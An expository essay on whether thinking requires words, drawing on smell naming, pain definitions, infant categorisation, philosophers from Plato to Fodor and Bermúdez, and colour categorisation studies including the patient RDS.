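# Does thought need words? How the question is tested on smell, pain, behaviour and inner speech

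## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers have long studied how language relates to thought, and psychologists and neuroscientists have taken up the subject more recently. One part of the question is whether someone can think about a kind of thing without having a word for it. For example, a woman opens a cupboard in a friend's kitchen and catches a smell she has met many times. She likes it, associates it with winter baking and her grandmother's house, and would recognise it again tomorrow. But she cannot say what it is until her friend tells her it is cloves.

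Researchers use the term "tip of the nose" for the state of recognising a smell without being able to name it. Cormiea and Fischer (2023), in *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels*, give the example of a person who smells a carrot, finds it earthy, clean and a little sweet, and is sure of having smelled it often, but cannot identify it. Capkan and Yildirim (2025), in *Cues for odor naming affect performance and brain connectivity*, explain that people in this state often know what sort of thing they are smelling, or the setting it comes from.

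Did the woman have a concept of cloves before she heard the word? One could say she did, since she recognised the smell and knew what went with it. One could also say she had only a feeling of familiarity and some memories until the word made them into a concept.

The case is also less clear than it looks, because she had used the word "clove" for years for the little brown spice in the jar. Perhaps she already had two concepts, one that went with the jar and one that went with the smell, and her friend told her that they were concepts of the same thing. Babylonian astronomers, for example, had two concepts of the planet Venus without realising it, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea describes in his entry on concepts (2024) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

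### The terms

A label is a word or other conventional mark that people attach to a kind of thing. "Clove" is a label, and so is "A1" if the people who use a jar marked "A1" use that mark for the kind of thing in it.

A category is a group of things that a person or animal treats as the same kind, whatever their origin. Allspice and cloves come from different plants but smell much alike, so one person may put the two smells in a single category while a cook puts them in separate ones.

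A concept is the mental ability to sort things into a category and use that sorting in further thought. Shea uses speech sounds to show why the second part of the definition matters. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as two different kinds of sound (a case of categorical perception), but hearing them this way does not require anything the hearer could use in deliberate thinking. Most people who hear the difference have never thought about it, so they may lack the concept even though they have the category.

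Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), set out the main views: a concept is a representation in the mind, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Shea takes the representation view, which is the usual one in cognitive science. The choice matters less when judging an experiment, because on any of these views the evidence is what people and animals do. Margolis and Laurence also show how to ask "can there be concepts without language?" in the terms of each view.

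Shea also distinguishes a concept from the information that someone stores with it. The woman in the kitchen has plenty of information about the smell (baking, winter, a particular house), but she may not have a concept that holds this information together and that she can think with.

Discrimination means telling two stimuli apart, which does not by itself show that they belong to different categories. Cormiea and Fischer measured it by asking people to sniff mixtures of brown sugar and black pepper and say which of two reference bottles each mixture smelled more like. The better people can tell the two smells apart, the more sharply their answers switch from one bottle to the other as the share of pepper rises. The task does not require people to name either smell, but the reference bottles were marked A and B, and those letters count as minimal labels under the definition above.

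Inner speech is the silent use of language in one's own head. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, calls it a silent conversation with the self and says it ranges from a voice with accent and tone to a compressed form in which the sounds of speech are faint or missing. Some people probably have none, although he doubts that present methods can identify them. Inner speech differs from knowing a label, since the woman knows the word "clove" all day but says it silently only now and then, if at all.

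Inner speech also differs from what philosophers call the "language of thought". In this theory, the mind works with internal symbols that combine somewhat as words do but need not be words of English or any other spoken language. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whom Kristen French interviewed for Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), thinks the phrase has added to the confusion between language and thinking. She compares thoughts to pieces of computer code and suggests that we can recognise a distinct thought by whether we could translate it into a sentence or a bit of program. A thought that we can translate into a sentence need not have started as one.

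A verbal report is what a person or system says about its own experience or reasoning. "I know this smell but I can't think what it is" is a verbal report, and reports like it are the main reason anyone knows about the tip-of-the-nose phenomenon. Such reports can be misleading. Cormiea and Fischer give the example of someone who says that the grass looks greener now that a grant proposal is finished. Few people would conclude that this person sees a different shade of green. Similarly, if the woman says that the smell became sharper and more clove-like once she knew its name, her report is good evidence of how she now describes the smell but weaker evidence that her experience of it changed.

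### Four achievements

"Recognising" a smell covers several abilities, and arguments about words and thought often go wrong by switching from one to another. Four of them, in rising order of difficulty, are telling smells apart, sorting them into kinds, remembering the kind, and reasoning with it. The friend in the kitchen could test each one without saying the word "cloves".

To test whether the woman can tell smells apart, the tester holds a jar of cloves and a jar of cinnamon under her nose and asks whether they smell the same. The woman could pass even if she had never smelled either before. She could also tell strong cloves from weak ones, even though she would not think of them as different kinds of thing.

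To test sorting, the friend puts out whole cloves, some stale ground cloves, an orange stuck with cloves, a cinnamon stick and a nutmeg, and asks the woman to group the ones that belong together. Grouping the first three takes more than good discrimination. The stale powder is fainter than the whole cloves and the orange smells strongly of orange, so she has to set aside differences that she can smell.

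Testing memory requires a delay, so a week later the friend offers the woman one jar from a new packet, with nothing to compare it to. On the first day she could have sorted the samples by sniffing back and forth between them. Now she has to rely on memory, and since she has never smelled this packet before, she must remember the kind rather than one particular jar.

Reasoning means using the kind to reach a conclusion that the smell alone does not supply. The woman smells it in the hall and concludes that somebody is baking. She notices that a cake lacks it and concludes that the baker did not follow her grandmother's recipe. The second inference is better evidence of reasoning, because she has to think of the smell while it is absent. Many theorists require more. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a thinker must be able to recombine concepts freely, a requirement known as the generality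 constraint. Someone who can think that the cake smells like that, and that the coat is wet, must also be able to think that the coat smells like that.

Researchers use the word "concept" for different points on this scale. Shea observes that scientists who ask whether an animal has a concept often want to know whether its behaviour generalises across a whole category, which is roughly sorting. Philosophers and many psychologists reserve the word for something that can figure in thinking. So two researchers may disagree about whether pigeons have a concept while agreeing about everything the birds did.

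On the philosopher Robert Brandom's especially strict view, an animal's representations are like thermometers. They respond reliably to some feature of the surroundings but play no proper part in inference. Margolis and Laurence reply that it is unclear which inferences would count as proper, and that animals do far more than detect things. Their first point seems right, and it also applies to tests on people. An experimenter who claims to have found reasoning should say what was inferred, and from what.

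Evidence from brain damage also supports treating these abilities separately. *Remembering what the nose knows* (2012), a review of smell and brain damage, reports that brain injuries can impair the ability to identify, name or remember smells while leaving intact the ability to detect them and tell them apart.

The scale does not include naming. The woman could manage all four achievements without the word "cloves", but she might be using other words. If she silently calls the thing "that Christmas smell", she can use that phrase to sort, remember and reason, so lacking the word "cloves" shows very little. Anyone who wants to show thought without words has to account for such phrases as well as the official name.

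### How old the disagreement is

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (in English at the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates describes thinking as talk that the soul has with itself. The soul asks itself questions and answers them, and when it stops doubting it has an opinion, which is a statement made "in silence with oneself". Socrates warns that he does not know this to be true and is only describing how it looks to him. Scholars dispute what Plato meant. Gacea argues in *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* that scholars have read the passage through much later ideas of a private inner space.

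In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle writes that spoken words are symbols of mental experiences, and that these experiences are the same for all peoples even though their speech sounds differ. His word for "symbol" had a concrete sense. Walz (2006) explains in *The Opening of On Interpretation* that two parties to a contract would break a coin or a bone and each keep half. The halves fit only because two people chose to break that coin. On this view, a Greek and a Persian who smell the same smoke have the same mental experience but attach different sounds to it.

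For Socrates, thinking is already a kind of talking, whereas Aristotle has words stand for something that people share whatever language they speak. The two views do not flatly contradict each other, because in these passages Aristotle does not say that anyone thinks without words, and Socrates does not say that the soul's silent talk is in Greek.

Modern writers have defended stronger versions of both positions. Bertrand Russell, whom Gary Stix quotes in Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*, held that language serves "to make possible thoughts which could not exist without it". Donald Davidson argued for a similar view in 1975. He reasoned that to believe something, one must understand that one could be wrong. This requires understanding the difference between true and false belief, which Davidson thought could arise only among creatures who interpret each other's speech.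 A creature without speech would then have no beliefs, and so no concepts. Margolis and Laurence object to an early step in the argument, because it is unclear why a creature needs the concept of belief in order to have any other concept.

On the other side, Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker argued that thought comes before language, partly because a child must already be able to think to learn a language. Pinker added that people seem to form new concepts before they find words for them. Fedorenko now argues that thought is independent of language, using brain scans and studies of people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

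### Why smell, pain and behaviour

A good test case is one where the word is missing but the thinking might still be there. Smell, pain and behaviour each supply such cases, and the word is missing for a different reason in each.

People can know the word for what they are smelling and still be unable to retrieve it. In *Odor knowledge, odor naming, and the “tip-of-the-nose” experience*, Jönsson and Stevenson ask the reader to imagine naming a lemon by sight, which is easy, and then by smell with no other clue. The smell seems very familiar, but the name is much harder to produce. An experimenter can therefore make the same object easy or hard for the same adult to name by changing only the sense involved. There is no equally convenient method using sight alone in healthy people, though some patients with brain damage have anomia, in which they cannot name an object although they understand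 what it is and what it is for.

Jönsson and Olsson, in *Knowing what we smell* (2012), separate naming a smell from identifying it, and argue that people mostly fail at identifying. On their account, the woman in the kitchen did not know that she was smelling cloves, so her difficulty was not an everyday form of anomia, in which a person knows what something is but cannot find the word. This weakens the simplest use of the example, which is to show that she had the whole concept and lacked only its name. It leaves open the more interesting question of how much she could do with the smell before she knew its source. Cormiea and Fischer say that smells are hard to name "at least in Western societies", so the example may not apply elsewhere.

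An adult who smells cloves has used language for decades, and it may affect the experience unnoticed. Pain extends the question to beings who have no language. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined pain as an unpleasant experience associated with actual or potential damage to the body, "or described in terms of such damage". Critics objected that newborns and animals cannot describe their pain. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force spent about two years on a revision. It considered "perceived as such damage" but dropped the phrase because it might also exclude them. The 2020 definition includes experiences "resembling" those associated with damage, and a note adds that inability to communicate does not rule out pain.

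The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, one of them Shea, had told the task force that the old definition confused being in pain with how one can tell that someone is in pain. The question about concepts could lead to the same confusion. An infant's inability to speak makes it harder to find out what the infant can think, but doesn't determine whether it thinks.

According to another note to the definition, people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences. So a newborn can be in pain without having a concept of pain, and a cry alone shows the experience and perhaps nothing further up the scale.

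Infants are also studied as observers of other people's behaviour. Song, Pruden and colleagues (2016), in *Prelinguistic foundations of verb learning*, studied how infants distinguish and group human actions before they have the verbs. Actions are hard to sort because they have no fixed outline, are over quickly and vary from person to person. To see two jumps as the same kind of thing, an observer has to disregard many differences. Languages also group actions differently, and not all of them distinguish cutting from breaking as English does. An infant who has not yet learned any verbs cannot have taken its groupings from the verbs of its parents' language, nor can it be sorting actions by silently naming them.

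## Deciding which claim is being tested

An infant who groups jumps together before knowing any verbs is good evidence against one claim about words and thought, and has almost no bearing on some others. People who argue about the subject often run together four claims:

- A thought consists of words. To think that the cake smells of cloves is to say so, aloud or in one's head.
- Nobody can acquire a concept without a word.
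- People use words while they think, at least in some tasks.
- Words only help. They make some thinking quicker or more accurate, but people could do the same thinking without them.

A single clear case of wordless thought would refute the claim that all thought consists of words. Silence doesn't show that a thought is wordless, since the woman at the cupboard may be talking to herself in her head about the smell. The thinker must be unable to use words, like someone who has lost language through brain damage and still works out a problem. A defender could fall back on the claim that some thoughts consist of words. No single case can refute that, so it is fair to ask which thoughts.

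The claim about acquiring concepts concerns a person's history, so the right test subject is someone who has never had the word. On the stronger version of the claim, each concept requires its own word. An English speaker who learned to sort and reason about a smell that English has no name for would refute it. On the weaker version, a thinker needs some language but not a word for each concept. The English speaker would not refute this version, because she might have built her concept from words she already had ("that Christmas smell"). Only a creature with no language at all, such as a young infant or an animal, could refute it.

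Whether people use words while thinking depends on the task. An experimenter could refute the claim that people use words for a particular task by giving them a verbal distraction and finding that they do no worse than with an equally hard nonverbal one. Brain scans can also provide evidence against the claim if the language network responds no more strongly as the task gets harder. A patient who manages the task without language does not refute it. For example, most people count stairs in words, but someone who has lost the words might keep track of the stairs in some other way.

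Some people claim that words help thought but are not necessary for it. This would be wrong if people who learn a name do no better than people who get the same practice without one, or if people who lack the name cannot do the task at all. The label-feedback hypothesis, that a learned word changes how its user perceives the things it names, is a claim that words help. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* that words also help people offload the partial results of their thinking. But digits and Venn diagrams do this too, and nobody yet knows whether words do it better.

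Some of these claims imply others. If every thought consists of words, then people use words whenever they think, and nobody has a concept before having words. But neither of those two claims implies that every thought consists of words. For example, a child might need the word "seven" to acquire the concept and later be able to think about seven without it.

An adult who reasons after losing language tells us nothing about how the concepts were learned. Kean and colleagues tested two people with severe aphasia who could still solve logic puzzles, which is evidence against the claim that logical thought consists of words. But both patients had lost their language as adults, so words might have helped them form the concepts and later become unnecessary. Kean and colleagues say their results do not address how children acquire logical concepts. Testing that would require someone who reasons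 without ever having had a language. The infant who groups jumps may show that the concept can come before the word, but as an adult she might still silently say "jump" every time she thinks about jumping.

### Sellars on the awareness of kinds

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars defended a strong version of the claim about acquisition in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Locke, Berkeley and Hume had disagreed about how people can think of red in general, as opposed to an exact shade of it. According to Sellars, all three took for granted that people are aware of the exact shades simply by having sensations of them. On that view, a child learns "crimson" by noticing crimson in its own experience and attaching the word to it.

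Sellars's case against the picture has four steps:

1. Having a sensation of red is different from being aware of something as red.
2. Suppose a child learns "red" by noticing that red things resemble one another, or by noticing that they are red. Then the child is already aware of a resemblance or a kind, which is what the account was supposed to explain.
3. So the link between the word and red things must form without any such noticing.
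4. Awareness of kinds therefore comes with language and not before it.

Sellars called the resulting view psychological nominalism. It holds that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". He thought it was a mistake to imagine a child learning its first language as someone like us in a strange forest on a dark night, already dimly aware of what is there and only having to make it out.

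Sellars thought that a parrot that squawked "red" at every tomato would not know what redness is, because that requires a great deal of other knowledge. He also distinguished thoughts from their expression in words, and equated thinking with talking only in a very loose sense. He held that concepts depend on acquiring a language, but not that thoughts are words, so the patients with aphasia are only weak evidence against his view.

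The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Sellars gives good reasons to think that sensation alone does not amount to awareness of a kind, but they do not show that only language could supply what is missing. Evolution might supply it, or learning that comes before speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives an example in which researchers trained honeybees to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had entered by. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. Bees that had learned to pick the non-matching colour picked the non-matching smell.

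Sellars could answer that the bees respond to sameness without being aware of it, which may well be true. But if a defender gives the same answer to every nonverbal test, the claim becomes true by definition and no experiment can test it. A defender can avoid this by saying in advance what a wordless creature would have to do to prove the claim wrong. A reasonable choice would be drawing a conclusion about something absent, as the woman did about the baker's recipe.

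### Davidson and the dog at the wrong tree

The blog Notes from the Wired retells a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm used to argue that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is the case from having the thought occur to one. He held that a dog could do the first without the second, and so could think something without telling itself what it thought. He therefore denied that all thinking consists of words.

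Donald Davidson, whose argument that only speakers have beliefs came up earlier, used the story for the opposite purpose in "Rational Animals" (1982). If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree? We could ask a person, but Davidson thought nothing in the dog's behaviour would favour one description over the other. He concluded that we are not entitled to the fine distinctions we make when we report what people believe.

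Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, beliefs need sentences only if nothing else has definite content, and Davidson did not show that. David Armstrong replied that when we say the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, we are only picking out what its belief is about, not describing how the dog conceives of trees. Others have added that experiments could narrow down the dog's way of thinking, for instance by testing whether it treats a telegraph pole as it treats an oak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson himself took his argument about the dog to weaken our confidence in saying what animals think, not to prove that they have no thoughts.

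His main argument goes further. Roskies sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any thoughts has language.

Davidson supports the second premise with an argument about surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson held that to be surprised, the man must realise his earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. The third premise rests on the claim that only creatures who interpret each other's speech can tell true belief from false. Davidson called this process triangulation, because two speakers compare their beliefs about one shared world.

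Whether the premises are true depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief, and Roskies tries several answers. One is that it requires understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Most psychologists think children understand this at about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. On this answer, then, the second premise is false. Some researchers think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, and if they are right, the third premise is false instead.

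Or perhaps it requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn reported showing five-month-old infants a toy, hiding it behind a screen, then hiding a second toy there. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies interprets this as surprise and concludes that infants pass Davidson's test more than a year before they have much language.

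Roskies also considers a middle position, that a believer must be able to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees appear to do some of this, since low-ranking ones go for food when a dominant chimpanzee cannot see it. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs, but Davidson gave no good reason to think a creature must do that to have beliefs of its own. Roskies thinks readers find Davidson's argument persuasive because they take "concept of belief" in an undemanding sense in the second premise and a demanding sense in the third.

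The philosopher Peter Carruthers disputes the account of surprise. He holds that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket", and sets off the usual reactions, such as wide eyes and closer attention. The man does not have to think about his beliefs as beliefs.

Carruthers and Roskies cannot both be completely right. If surprise is as simple as Carruthers says, then the surprise of Wynn's infants does not show that they have the concept of belief, and so does not show that the concept comes before language. But this does not help Davidson. Surprise was his reason for thinking that believers need the concept of belief, so he loses his second premise instead of his third.

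Davidson holds that a thinker needs some language. He does not hold that a thinker needs a word for each kind of thing, or that thoughts consist of words. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he gave neither thought nor speech priority over the other. The woman who cannot name the cloves is not a counterexample to his claim, since she speaks English, but an animal or infant with a belief would be.

### Fodor and the language of thought

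Jerry Fodor started close to where Sellars did and went the other way. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that learning a spoken language requires already having an inner one. Applied to the word "lemon", the reasoning is:

1. To learn "lemon" is to learn which things the word applies to.
2. A child learns this by forming a hypothesis and checking it against examples.
3. The correct hypothesis is that "lemon" applies to lemons, and a child who cannot already represent lemons cannot form it.
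4. So the child has the concept before the word.

Sellars and Fodor agree that a child who learns a word by noticing what it applies to must already have the concept. Sellars infers that children do not learn words that way, while Fodor infers that they already have the concepts. Fodor's argument is therefore the most direct reply to Sellars, but it depends on the premise that children do learn words that way, which Sellars would reject. The infants who group actions before learning verbs give Fodor some support, at least for those actions, if grouping them is enough to have a concept.

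The same question arises for the inner language. If children learned it by testing hypotheses, they would need a further language in which to form those hypotheses. Fodor concluded that nobody learns it. He compared it to a computer's machine language, which the computer runs without having learned it. His conclusion is hard to accept because the argument seems to apply to "carburettor" as well as to "lemon", and almost nobody believes that infants are born with the concept of a carburettor.

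The usual reply is that a learner can build a new concept from simpler ones. If "lemon" means something like a sour yellow fruit, the child needs only the simpler concepts in advance. Fodor doubted that many words have definitions of this kind, and good ones are hard to find. Another reply is that children acquire some concepts without testing hypotheses at all. Fodor moved some way towards this view in 2008, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he distinguished "innate" from "unlearned". Experience might cause someone to have a concept without that person inferring anything from it. Such a concept would be unlearned, in Fodor's sense, but not present from birth.

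An experiment with chimpanzees is also awkward for Fodor. Roskies reports that chimpanzees without symbol training failed to sort pairs of objects by whether the pairs showed the same relation, while chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" succeeded. It looks as if the tokens gave them the concept. Fodor could reply that they already had it and the tokens only made it easier to use. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know whether some other training, without tokens, would ever have brought the untrained chimpanzees to the same level.

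The language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner language, which many writers call Mentalese. The theory is much older than Fodor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the first systematic treatment in about 1323. The meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on its symbols and their arrangement, as in English, but Mentalese has no sounds. On this theory, a person believes that whales are mammals when a Mentalese sentence with that meaning plays a certain role in their mind.

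One argument for a language of thought is that anybody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This makes sense if both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order. Another is that people can keep forming new thoughts without any obvious limit (John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter), although their brains are finite. A small stock of symbols and some rules for combining them would explain that too.

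Fodor thinks that thoughts consist of Mentalese symbols, which could be called words. This report uses "word" only for words of a public language such as English, and he denies that thoughts consist of those. He also denies that people need the word for a concept before they can have the concept. His argument leaves open whether people talk to themselves while they think, and whether doing so helps them.

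Recent defenders have updated the case. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue, as Fodor did, from what the best theories in cognitive science assume. They look for signs of language-like structure, such as separable parts and symbols for "not" or "or", in adult thought, in visual perception, and in the reasoning of infants and animals. Kean and colleagues found that the brain's language network showed little or no extra response when healthy adults had to reason harder, and conclude that the language of thought is not a natural language such as English.

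That conclusion is narrower than Fodor's theory, because thinking might take place outside English without taking place in any language. Kean and colleagues mention the rival theory that people reason by building something like a mental scale model of a situation. They think the most promising theory that uses abstract symbols is a version of Mentalese in which thoughts are like small computer programs that can handle probabilities.

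Maps are another alternative, and most researchers accept that mammals navigate using mental maps. A map can show the cat in the oak, but it is hard to see how one could show only that the cat is not in the oak, or that it is in either the oak or the maple. Many cognitive scientists therefore think the mind uses several formats, some like sentences and some like maps or pictures.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, is more sceptical. He argues that only digital machinery, like an ordinary computer, could process Mentalese as Fodor described it, and that Fodor's version is wrong because brains do not work like that. He accepts a more modest version, in which some human brain activity mirrors part of the structure of natural language, and both supports language and draws support from it. This version may well be correct, but it makes the language of thought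 much more like English than Fodor wanted, and it gives little reason to expect one in infants or bees.

### Bermúdez on what wordless thinkers can do

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez tries to say how a creature without language could have definite beliefs, and what it could not think about. To find out what an animal believes, he starts from what it wants. On his account, a true belief is one that leads the animal to act in a way that satisfies its desires. Malcolm's dog wants the cat and barks up the oak, which would make sense if the cat were in the oak, so the dog believes the cat is there. This method gives an answer to Davidson's doubts about whether the dog's belief has definite content, although it takes further experiments to tell whether the dog distinguishes oaks from other trees.

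Bermúdez then argues that wordless thought has a limit:

1. Some reasoning involves thinking about thoughts, for example about whether a thought is true or whether somebody else believes it.
2. To think about a thought, one has to hold it in mind as an object.
3. The only way to do that is to say, write or call to mind a sentence that expresses it.
4. So a creature without language cannot think about thoughts.

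Bermúdez argues that language is needed for reasoning with "if" and "or", reasoning about what is possible, and reasoning about other people's beliefs and desires. On his account, animals and infants can think only about observable states of affairs. They may still reason in a way that resembles logic, for instance by treating "present" and "absent" as opposites without a general concept of "not".

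The third step is the most open to challenge. If Fodor is right, people have Mentalese sentences as well as English ones, and perhaps the Mentalese ones could serve the same purpose. Bermúdez answers that Mentalese is unconscious, so nobody can inspect its sentences. Robert Lurz disputes the limit, arguing that some animals do represent what others believe and want as explaining how those others will act. Chimpanzees that go for food a dominant animal cannot see are possible evidence for this, but they may only be tracking what the other chimpanzee sees, which is less than tracking what it believes.

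Bermúdez therefore denies that thought in general consists of words, and that a concept always requires one. But he holds that to think about a thought, a person must have a sentence available at the time, and that having once learned a language is not enough. So adults who have lost language count as evidence against him, though not against Sellars. The patients Kean and colleagues tested guessed at a hidden rule, checked the guess against new examples and revised it. This looks like thinking about whether a thought is true. Bermúdez could reply that a person can drop a guess that fails without considering it as a guess, much as Carruthers's surprised man never considers his belief about the coin.

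## How to test for a category without using its name

To test whether a creature needs words to have a concept, researchers first have to find out whether it has the category. Asking someone "is this blue?" doesn't help much, because answering requires the word as well as the category. So researchers look for signs of a category in how easily people tell things apart.

The best-known sign is categorical perception, which means that two stimuli are easier to tell apart when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even though the physical distance between them is equal in both cases. Members of the same category may seem more alike than they are (assimilation), members of different categories may seem more different than they are (accentuation), or both may happen.

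### The procedure

Psychologists developed the test on speech sounds. Emory University's *Categorical Perception* explains it with "ba" and "pa", which differ mainly in the delay between the opening of the mouth and the start of vibration in the vocal cords. A natural "ba" has no delay and a natural "pa" has a delay of about 50 milliseconds, but a computer can generate everything in between. The test has three steps:

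1. Build a series of sounds that runs from "ba" to "pa" in equal steps, say five milliseconds each.
2. Find the boundary by playing the sounds in a random order and asking which kind each one is. People usually switch from "ba" to "pa" abruptly.
3. Play pairs of sounds that are the same number of steps apart, some on one side of the boundary and some on opposite sides, and measure how often people can tell them apart.

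*Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) describes how the psychologist Alvin Liberman and his colleagues carried out the third step. Listeners heard three sounds, A, B and X, and judged whether X was the same as A or B, without having to name any of them. They did best when A and B fell on opposite sides of a category boundary.

The second step uses the names, so the procedure as a whole is not a non-verbal task. An experimenter can avoid this problem by having one group name the stimuli and another compare them. If the same people do both, it helps to run the comparison first.

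In this example with invented numbers, six colour patches run from green to blue in equal steps. One group names each patch, and another group compares neighbouring patches using Liberman's method.

| Pair of patches | How often people call each one "green" | Score if people used only the category | Actual score (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 and 3 | 100%, 90% | 50.5% | 66% |
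| 3 and 4 | 90%, 10% | 82% | 88% |
| 4 and 5 | 10%, 0% | 50.5% | 65% |
| 5 and 6 | 0%, 0% | 50% | 63% |

The boundary lies between patches 3 and 4. People score 88% on that pair and an average of 64.5% on the other four, so the category effect is 23.5 percentage points.

The third column shows the score people would get if they remembered only each patch's category. When they put A and B in the same category, they would have to guess and be right half the time. When they put them in different categories, they would pick the one whose category matched X. Goldstone and Hendrickson give a formula for this score, [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²] / 2, where p₁ and p₂ are how often people put each stimulus in the first category. For patches 3 and 4, the difference is 0.8, its square is 0.64, and the score is 0.82.

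Real people usually do better than this formula predicts, as the invented ones do, so they must perceive more than the category. But the formula is more accurate when people have to remember the sounds for longer, presumably because they forget the exact sound before they forget the category. This matters for colour, because a word is a convenient way to remember a category.

A peak in sensitivity at a category boundary does not show where the category came from. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that, for some series of speech sounds, four-month-old infants have peaks in sensitivity at the same points as adults. The boundaries in languages may have formed where human hearing was already sharp. Learning can also produce a peak. Expert musicians, unlike novices, show one for pitch, and people who have just learned to sort new shapes show one too.

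### Colour, and a man who lost its names

Colour suits the method well because hue changes continuously, yet people divide it into named groups, and languages divide it in different places. The main difficulty is making the steps equal. Equal steps in wavelength do not look equal, so researchers measure distance in colour spaces designed to make equal distances look equally different, which they do only approximately.

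The psychologist Jules Davidoff argued that people group colours by the similarity of their names rather than by how similar they look. If so, someone who lost the names should lose the categories too. Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019), in *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, tested this with a 54-year-old man known as RDS. A stroke in 2014 left him unable to read, blind in the right half of his visual field, and struggling to name colours, although he noticed no change in how colours looked. His ability to tell yellow from blue was somewhat weak, perhaps because of diabetes, but he could easily see all the colours in the experiment.

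The researchers first asked RDS to name 34 patches, three times each. When he tried to name a chromatic colour (any colour except black, white and grey), he often first thought of an object of that colour. For example, he would reason that a patch was the colour of blood and so must be red.

RDS next did a sorting task in which he saw two discs, each divided into two colours. He had to point to the disc whose colours belonged to the same category. For example, one disc might have two shades of blue and the other a brown and a red. Neither the instructions nor the answers used a colour name. In a comparison task with the same discs, he heard a colour name and had to point to the disc that contained that colour. Seventeen men of similar age and education also did both tasks.

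| Task | RDS | Matched controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming black, white and grey | 83% | 98% |
| Naming chromatic colours | 34% | 93% |
| Finding a named chromatic colour | 76% | 99% |
| Finding the disc with two colours of one kind | 80% | 90% |

Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues chose same-category pairs that were as far apart as possible and different-category pairs that were as close as possible, so that RDS could not do the sorting task by picking the disc whose halves looked more alike. For example, two of the greens were about 81 units apart, while a green and a yellow were only 35 units apart. To decide which colours counted as green or yellow, they had asked 17 French speakers to match 320 colours to 11 names. With few exceptions, they kept only colours on which at least 90% of the answers agreed.

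RDS might have used his remaining naming ability to sort the colours. If so, he should have sorted better on the trials where he could also find the named colour, but there was no sign of this. Including a black, white or grey patch raised his odds of finding the named colour about tenfold but made no significant difference to his sorting. This is useful evidence, though a null result from one patient cannot rule out a modest contribution from names.

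RDS scored similarly on the two tasks, with 80% on sorting and 76% on finding a named colour, so the argument depends on comparing him with healthy people. They found the named colour almost every time but got one sorting trial in ten wrong, which put RDS 23 points below them on names and 10 points below on sorting. His sorting deficit was just large enough to be statistically significant, although his score was within the range of 39 younger people (71% to 100%). His sorting is better described as largely spared than as intact.

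RDS probably could not have scored 80% by sorting the patches with silent phrases such as "blood colour", just as the woman at the cupboard might think "that Christmas smell". He would have had to link patches to objects reliably, and Bartolomeo (2021) reports in *Color Vision Deficits* that he could not choose the right patch for an object shown in grey, although he could tell whether a coloured object had the right colour.

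Brain scans suggested why he had lost the names. The stroke had destroyed the areas of his left hemisphere that respond to colour. The matching areas on the right still responded, but they had unusually weak connections to a part of the left temporal lobe that works with the language network in healthy people. He could still see colours, but little information about them seems to have reached the language network.

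The case of RDS is strong evidence that an adult can sort colours while unable to retrieve their names. As with the patients who had aphasia, it leaves open whether he needed language to form the categories, especially since the researchers scored his answers against French colour categories. Names might also make sorting quicker, as Bartolomeo allows, but the task would not have shown this because it had no time limit.

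### Keeping the words busy

Patients like RDS are rare, so most researchers test healthy people and use verbal interference, which keeps their language busy while they do another task. Participants might repeat a syllable over and over, read words aloud or hold a string of digits in mind. According to a standard theory of working memory, this occupies the system that stores speech sounds for a couple of seconds and refreshes them by silent repetition. Participants would then find it hard to turn a colour into a word and remember the word. If the category effect disappears under verbal interference but not under an equally hard non-verbal task, it probably depended on words.

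Roberson and Davidoff (2000), in *The categorical perception of colors and facial expressions*, used this method in five experiments. Participants saw a colour and, after a delay, had to pick it out from two colours. They normally did better when the wrong colour belonged to a different category. This advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task during the delay, but remained when they did a visual one. The verbal task also removed the advantage for facial expressions. However, speakers of Yucatec Maya, who have no separate everyday words for anger and disgust, still show a category effect between those two expressions.

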